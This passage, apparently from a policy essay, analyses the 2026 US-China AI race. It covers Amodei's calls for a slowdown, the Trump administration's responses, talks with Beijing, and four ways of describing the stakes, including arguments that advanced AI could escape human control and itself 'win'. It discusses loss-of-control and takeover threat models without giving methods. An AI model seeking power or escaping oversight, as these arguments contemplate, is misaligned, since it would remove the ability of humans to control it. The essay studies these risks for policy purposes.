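The article's estimate is even more favourable for delaying releases. If China gains about six months by following American companies, and those companies hold each model back for an extra six months, the balance may hardly change. But as the article acknowledges, this would not slow development. A company could keep using the unreleased model to build the next one, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. Delaying a release also would not stop spies from stealing the model.

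Critics say that asking for a lead defeats the request for a slowdown. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It draws on a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes a type of race in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to take advantage. In the model, that race ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. Yet Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing.

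This is a fair criticism of where he put his effort. He could reply that chip controls work whatever Chinese leaders believe, and that nobody knows how to make those leaders more afraid. The two policies may also conflict, because a government that sees warnings of danger as an excuse to hold it back is less likely to believe them.

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what leading means. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories that use AI, and a slightly better test score does not give a country more drones. He also warns that China might respond to a growing American lead by attacking, or moving against Taiwan, while it still could. Amodei's plan to be careful once ahead does little to resolve this security dilemma, because China would have to trust him and every American president.

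Bauschard is less convincing when he accuses Amodei of assuming that AI in Chinese hands would stay obedient, because the passage he quotes begins with the risk that it would not.

Other critics object to who is calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits agreed among today's leading companies could help them stay ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, criticizes the plan from the opposite side, agreeing with Trump that the winner of the AI race wins everything.

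A limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would also be difficult to verify. In his September essay, Amodei set out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on biological weapons made with AI to a full pause. He modelled the limit on self-improvement on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that self-improvement is much harder to count than missiles, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

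According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published data in November showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. This would at least give everyone a common measure to discuss, but a country could cheat by publishing false figures.

### The administration's answer

The table lists the US government's main responses in order. Limits on chip sales count as racing here because they are meant to keep a rival behind.

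| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Trump rejects a slowdown and says "whoever wins AI wins" | Racing |
| 25 September | Agreement with China on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue | Cooperation |
| 29 September | Voluntary White House accord with six companies | Oversight |
| 4 October | Creation of the Super Intelligence Force | Racing and oversight |
| 16 November | New limits on remote access to advanced chips | Racing |
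| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree that humans should stay involved in military decisions | Cooperation |

Trump responded to Amodei's essay within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", according to the New Indian Express, and the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

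These two statements are much closer to Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage than anything Trump's advisers said in 2025, when they defined winning as market share. They also match what critics of intelligence explosion talk predict, since both men described the prize and Trump dismissed the danger. But the appeals to slow down probably did not give them the idea. In May, before the employees' letter and both of Amodei's essays on pacing, Trump had already refused to sign an order on AI because it might get in the way of the American lead. Bessent must have spoken before 12 September, because Amodei's essay cites him with approval. There, a chief executive took up an official's claim about the prize, whereas critics usually say the influence runs the other way.

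On 29 September, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). He told reporters that "artificial" means fake, "and it's not fake", a reason unrelated to machines that improve themselves. American officials who write about leading the world in super intelligence may now mean chatbots, so the phrase is no longer good evidence that they expect an intelligence explosion.

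The accord of the same day was the closest the administration came to what Amodei had asked for. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia were among the six signatories. The auditor somewhat resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, whereas Amodei had been calling since June for a law that would let the government block a model. The accord also doesn't limit how quickly companies can improve their AI.

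Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He told the group to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Choosing an intelligence chief fits a government that regards AI as a security matter. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

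In other respects the Force looks more like an ordinary committee than an emergency programme. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists its other leaders as the head of the consumer protection agency, a Pentagon technology official and the director of the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Unlike the Manhattan Project that the congressional commission wanted in 2024, it will not do its own research.

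None of these measures was secret or required researchers to keep their work secret. The clearest move toward secrecy came in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that the department cited undefined national security concerns. That month Anthropic had also published *When AI builds itself*, a report about AI that could build its own successors. The department may have had the report in mind, but a simpler explanation is the models' skill at hacking, which had worried officials since the spring.

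### Talks with Beijing

The agreement with China came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on the subject for November. CBS News also reported an agreement to improve communication between the two militaries in a crisis. These precautions are useful, but the two countries can take them without slowing their race to develop AI. Trump made the limits of this cooperation plain as Xi went home, saying of the technology, "I'm not looking to open it up."

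On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Amodei had asked for both tighter chip controls and a slowdown in the same essay, and the administration had now granted only the first. This fits critics' argument that officials act on the requests that suit them. But the United States had been limiting China's access to chips for years without his encouragement. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributed the latest limits to divisions within the administration.

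China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and a suspended Chinese ban on selling certain critical minerals to the United States was due to resume later that month. This fits the charge that such measures provoke a response, but the dispute was about trade in chips and minerals, not about who would build superintelligence first.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days after the new rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the mood as warm. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. He added that the limits on chips would continue. China promised more cooperation on AI in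 its account of the meeting, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Neither side announced a way to verify what was said.

Trump's language had softened a little since September, and he no longer sounded as if he were describing a hoax. In a speech the same day, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he said the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful". But he then ruled out "any form of globalist regulation".

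### Forecasts and accidents

The appeals and the Hugging Face attack came so close together that it is hard to tell which officials were responding to. The July letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The organisers may have started earlier, since a week is a short time to collect more than 1,200 signatures at rival companies, but the news must have made people more willing to sign.

The months before the attack offer a rough comparison. In June Amodei asked for compulsory testing and Anthropic published its report on AI that builds AI, but the government did not introduce the testing or anything like it. The incident channel, the accord and the Force all came after the attack. They also look more like responses to an accident than to a forecast, since the channel with China is for incidents and the Force is to examine how companies report breaches and hacks. A government worried mainly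 about an intelligence explosion would have taken an interest in how fast AI was improving itself, and none of these measures limits that.

Commentators at the time also gave the accident more weight. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses why the attack got through to the public when years of warnings about human extinction had not. One speaker, Jasmine Sun, thought it had merged with existing anger about data centres. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, names the attack first among the causes of the new mood, ahead of Amodei's essay and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher worried about misaligned AI. The approaching midterm elections also gave a president whose party was about to face angry voters a reason to sign something about safety.

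Still, the forecasts probably affected how people understood the accident. Amodei admitted that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small. Without years of warnings about AI escaping human control, officials might have treated the attack as another security failure at a technology company.

Altman said the attack had also forced OpenAI to pause training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. Anthropic's six-week delay had more to do with Amodei's argument, since he presented the delay as an example of pacing.

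Some members of Congress focused more on the danger of superintelligent AI than on what could be gained from it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning it permanently, and Casar responded to Amodei's second essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." By contrast, thezvi reports in *AI #191* that a draft bill Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which leaked in October, was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already under discussion. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic gives other companies a reason to race too.

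## Ways of stating the stakes without a single winner

When Amodei asked for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". If describing AI as a contest with one winner encourages racing, another description might do less harm. Researchers have proposed at least four: everyone would lose control of superintelligence together, AI is an ordinary technology, its gains are large enough to share, or rivals can slow down together and check on each other. Only the joint slowdown proposal deals directly with the possibility of one country gaining a decisive advantage, and it puts the chance of such a slowdown at 20% at most. There is very little evidence about how any of the four would affect officials.

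Accounts of the stakes without a single winner all have to compete with the us-versus-them account of AI. Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that the us-versus-them account wins government support but also gives China a reason to join a risky race.

In the worked example in the game theory section, a government's choice depended on how it valued a rival's victory and how much danger it thought racing would add. The table shows how each framing would change these beliefs.

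| Framing | What an official would hear | Value of a rival's victory | Perceived risk of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss of control | Whoever builds it, the machine wins. | Little change | Rises |
| Normal technology | The country that uses AI best will gain most, and the others can catch up. | Rises | Falls |
| Shared gains | There will be more than enough for both of us. | Rises, if the official trusts the rival to share | Little change |
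| Verified slowdown | We will slow down if you do, and each of us can check. | Matters less, because neither side should win alone | Little change |

A framing also has to be true. People who defend talk of an intelligence explosion could fairly reject a framing that calmed officials by misleading them, because it would leave governments unprepared.

### Nobody stays in control

In a classic arms race, either side could in theory win. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is different because "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway. Each sprinter can believe he is the responsible one, even though his haste endangers everyone.

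Rendall and colleagues add the danger of war to the danger of losing control of AI. They think racing would encourage governments to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. They also think it would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

The risk of losing control also gives rivals something to cooperate on. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think each has a reason to share what it learns about making AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a method for making AI do what its owner wants could also make it more useful to the owner's army, while permissive action links don't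 make weapons more powerful.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the strongest version of the argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AGI as AI that combines autonomy, broad abilities and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans, and writes that it "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He thinks many of the dangers would remain even if researchers learned to make such systems do what people want, because companies and governments would hand over more and more of their work to AI. He prefers "Tool AI", which can be very capable but never combines all three properties, and he wants legal limits on the computing power developers can use.

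An official who fully accepted this would expect disaster whether her country hurried or not. Both choices would then have a value of zero in the worked example. So Aguirre's argument is a reason not to build superintelligence at all, but it doesn't help a government decide how fast to go if it expects its rival to build it anyway.

No one can honestly assure an official that superintelligence will escape human control. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite a survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of such AI emerging by 2043. That leaves a substantial possibility that someone builds superintelligence and keeps control of it. In that case, whoever loses the race is in as much trouble as Aschenbrenner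 said, and the warning that everyone could lose control offers no protection.

This may explain why the warning does not always persuade people who understand it. Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War saying "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Vance's doubts about a pause, after he read "AI 2027", fit this pattern.

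Grace has found the argument hard to get across, because people point out that the companies say they are racing and are plainly going fast. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) answers that people can race without a good reason to. Chess champions who play chess at an event that gives prizes only for checkers are making a strategic mistake, however hard they play. She suggests imagining several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

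Comparing AI to the Trojan horse shows the prize and the danger in one picture, which helps because the prize is otherwise quicker to explain. The comparison is accurate because it leaves open what is inside. Its weakness is that the Trojans did not build their horse, while a company that has trained its own AI may feel sure it knows what is inside.

### A technology like electricity

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a prize for whoever develops advanced AI first. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country gains more from using AI widely than from having the best model a few months early.

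Official bodies in Washington and Beijing have compared AI to electricity. This comparison makes losing an AI race less frightening, because people don't expect to be conquered by a country just because it electrified its factories first.

But it also makes racing seem safer. Suppose an official values a rival's victory at 80 and, because AI seems so ordinary, puts the risk of disaster at 1% with caution and 4% with racing. If the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, then:

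Value of caution = 0.99 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80) = 85.1

Value of racing = 0.96 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80) = 88.3

The government races, although it would not much mind losing. With the original risks of 5% and 20%, it would have been cautious. A message that plays down both the prize and the danger can therefore leave the incentive to race intact. The Trump administration's race for market share in 2025 looked much like this. Such a government is less likely to hide its laboratories or refuse to sell chips, but it may still treat safety rules as a handicap.

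The normal-technology view would be badly wrong if AI could take over the work of improving AI. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours, "AI 2027"'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his median estimate for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. He said people have often named barriers that would stop AI progress, and each fell within a couple of years. He thinks the best remaining candidate is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. He considers this less of an obstacle in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data.

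Kokotajlo's forecast is mainly about work inside a few laboratories, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view is about the rest of the economy, so both could look right for a while. AI might automate its own development years before most hospitals learn to use it well. Kokotajlo complains about this order, and says the world would be better off if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". An official who judged AI by how slowly businesses adopted it would see little to worry about, even as one laboratory pulled ahead of the others.

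Scepticism about superintelligence can be reasonable without being a safe basis for policy. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Their example shows only that a strange threat can exist, and gives little indication of how likely this one is. But it is reason enough not to tell governments that "AI is a normal technology" as though that were settled. The advice that goes with that claim, to spread AI widely and use it well, is sensible whether or not the claim is true.

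### Enough for everyone

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI could be transformative but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if AI makes the world vastly richer, fighting over shares of that wealth would not be worth the risk. He calls this outcome "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Rendall and colleagues cite Drexler for the idea that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict.

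A simple calculation shows why the size of the gains matters. Take two countries with equal economies, and suppose that each country values every doubling of its wealth equally. If they share the gains from AI, both economies grow by a factor of G. If they fight over AI instead, the winner gets both shares and the loser stays where it is today. A country should then gamble on taking everything only if its chance of winning is above

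log G / log (2G)

The threshold is 50% if AI doubles the two economies, 77% if it makes them ten times larger, and 87% if it makes them a hundred times larger. Here, a belief in very rapid growth is a reason for restraint, even though such growth is part of what makes an intelligence explosion alarming.

This framing makes a rival's victory seem more valuable, but only to an official who believes the rival would share the gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal that the leading country promise to share its gains faces the same difficulty.

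Even honest sharing could fail if the two sides grew at different rates. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. Both countries become fantastically rich, but after ten years America's economy has grown about nine times as much as China's, and America could easily crush its rival. People whose incomes double every year might not care about the gap, but their generals would. The calculation above leaves this out because it compares each country's wealth only with its own past.

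Some shortages might also remain. Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in a forthcoming paper, which Rendall and colleagues cite, that AI cannot end scarcity. No amount of growth would let both sides control Taiwan, for example.

Drexler's later work suggests one way to protect the weaker country. Rendall and colleagues list him among several writers who want to steer AI towards forms that help defenders more than attackers. If that worked, a country that fell behind would lose money but keep its independence, without having to rely on its rival's generosity. Rendall and colleagues think more research is needed on whether anyone can shift the balance between attack and defence in this way.

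### Slowing down together

After "AI 2027", Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote a scenario that they would like to come true. They announced it in July 2026 in *AI 2040* and called it Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal.

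Kokotajlo summarised it in four principles:

- Buy time by forbidding intelligence explosions, so that AI improves every year but not wildly.
- Make AI research completely transparent, while keeping customers' conversations private.
- Spread AI widely, so that no company or country has a monopoly.
- Make the progress reversible, so that neither side is better placed to race if the deal breaks down.

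The two governments don't have to trust each other. As Alexander explains, they begin by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They then use customer records to find existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks it would take only one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the price of a new data centre.

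In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, use AI from other companies and countries to monitor them, and have them research how to control smarter AI. Life still changes quickly, with the economy growing by about 85% a year by 2033 and only 8% of Americans in paid jobs a few years later.

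China agrees partly because it shares America's worries and partly because it is losing, and an enforced tie is better than defeat. The framing changes what officials expect their rival to do, which decides the outcome of a trust dilemma. It doesn't require them to stop fearing a rival's victory or to become more afraid of the technology.

Plan A also gives more weight to the possibility of a decisive advantage than the other three framings do. The AI Futures Project assumes that China hides 1.5% of its chips and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan has a deadline.

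The estimate depends heavily on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. If costs kept falling about tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, 1.5% of today's chips could do the work all of them do now in less than two years. Some of the fall comes from better chips, which a secret project might not get, and the agreement is meant to slow the rest. But complete openness about research would also give cheaters every new method. Kokotajlo answers that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the legal ones, so whatever it built would face more advanced AI elsewhere.

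A slowdown that collapsed might be worse than none, because the world would have kept making chips. Kokotajlo thinks a race that resumed later could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Arms control agreements do collapse, and Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Kokotajlo therefore proposes that if a slowdown deal collapsed, both sides would destroy the data centres built since it began. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that each side's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach. The deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues also relies on leaving data centres exposed to attack, but it uses the threat in place of an agreement rather than to enforce one.

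The same critique praises Plan A for being rigorous about what inspectors can count, but argues that this isn't enough because people still have to interpret the evidence, such as by deciding whether a discrepancy in the records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project. An official who already distrusts China will probably see a secret project, and better monitoring equipment would do little to change that.

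MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that is more open about the drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that such a deal would cede America's technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. MIRI recommends the treaty anyway because it considers racing more dangerous. Plan A also gives up the lead, since one of its aims is to let other countries catch up. Officials who have heard for years that the lead matters more than anything else would need a very good reason to give it up.

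The reason for governments to agree to a verified slowdown is the intelligence explosion, and this is the plan's main political difficulty. A reader who commented on the announcement pointed out that the plan assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028. The reader wrote that a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to make the deal, while one that does might prefer to take over the AI companies, an outcome the reader thought the scenario had neglected. So campaigners for a slowdown have to describe the prize, which critics say drives governments to race, but they can describe a way out along with it.

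The AI Futures Project, which supports Plan A, puts the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but better than the alternatives. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes him as saying it is still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

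### What experiments and polls have found

The best-known experiment on how to talk about an AI race is several years old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, and published the results in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, describes the design. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race, and were spending billions of dollars on such things as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The researchers then randomly assigned some people to read one of three short news articles:

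- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Afterwards, people said how much they agreed with investing more in military AI, even at the risk of worsening the arms race, and with working hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

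The nationalist article and the one about common humanity had no detectable effect on support for either policy. Only the article with the Musk quotation changed opinion, reducing support for military investment. The chapter puts the reduction at 27%, but GovAI's executive summary of the report says the information "slightly" reduced support, so the figure probably doesn't mean that a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

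The failure of the nationalist article is mildly reassuring for people who worry about race talk. But everyone in the study, including those who read no article, had already heard that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show what happens when people hear about a race for the first time. Oddly, two articles with the same warning about war had different effects. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive than Hawking on this subject, or the talk of common humanity weakened the warning, or the difference was due to chance.

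Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. People who read the Musk article were more likely to treat racing and cooperating as alternatives, so the researchers concluded that anyone warning about an arms race needs to explain the trade-off. Another part of the survey somewhat supports the framing about shared loss of control. When asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on various problems, people gave the highest average probability, 48%, to making sure AI shares human values, and the lowest, 40%, to preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties.

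None of the articles mentioned superintelligence or a decisive advantage, and experiments that directly compare the four framings are hard to find. More recent evidence comes mostly from polls. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and concluded that the public broadly agrees with the White House's description of a race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reached nearly the opposite conclusion by making people choose. In April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China, and in March 2025 a majority of 2,299 registered voters had preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

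These results are compatible, because a person can care about leading and care more about safety. People sound like supporters of a race when asked only about leadership, but most of them accept the risk of falling behind when the question mentions the possible downsides of leading.

Whoever pays for a poll can influence its questions. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported on a poll that found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants both guardrails and copyright protection, commissioned the poll.

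An international agreement on AI would need support in China and the United States, where the public seems least interested in one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. People who saw AI as riskier were more in favor of putting safety ahead of innovation. Campaigners warning about loss of control would hope for this, but the correlation doesn't show that telling people about the risk would change their minds.

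Public support for a description also doesn't show that officials will adopt it. None of these surveys tested ministers, generals or presidential advisers, who hear the arguments in other settings and answer to other people. Abiri argues that politicians use the race narrative as a tool, limiting regulation at home and reducing international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. A politician who finds the narrative useful has little reason to drop it just because voters prefer another description. In March 2025 most American voters surveyed by Change Research wanted stricter rules even if these somewhat reduced competitiveness, but four months later the White House published "Winning the Race".
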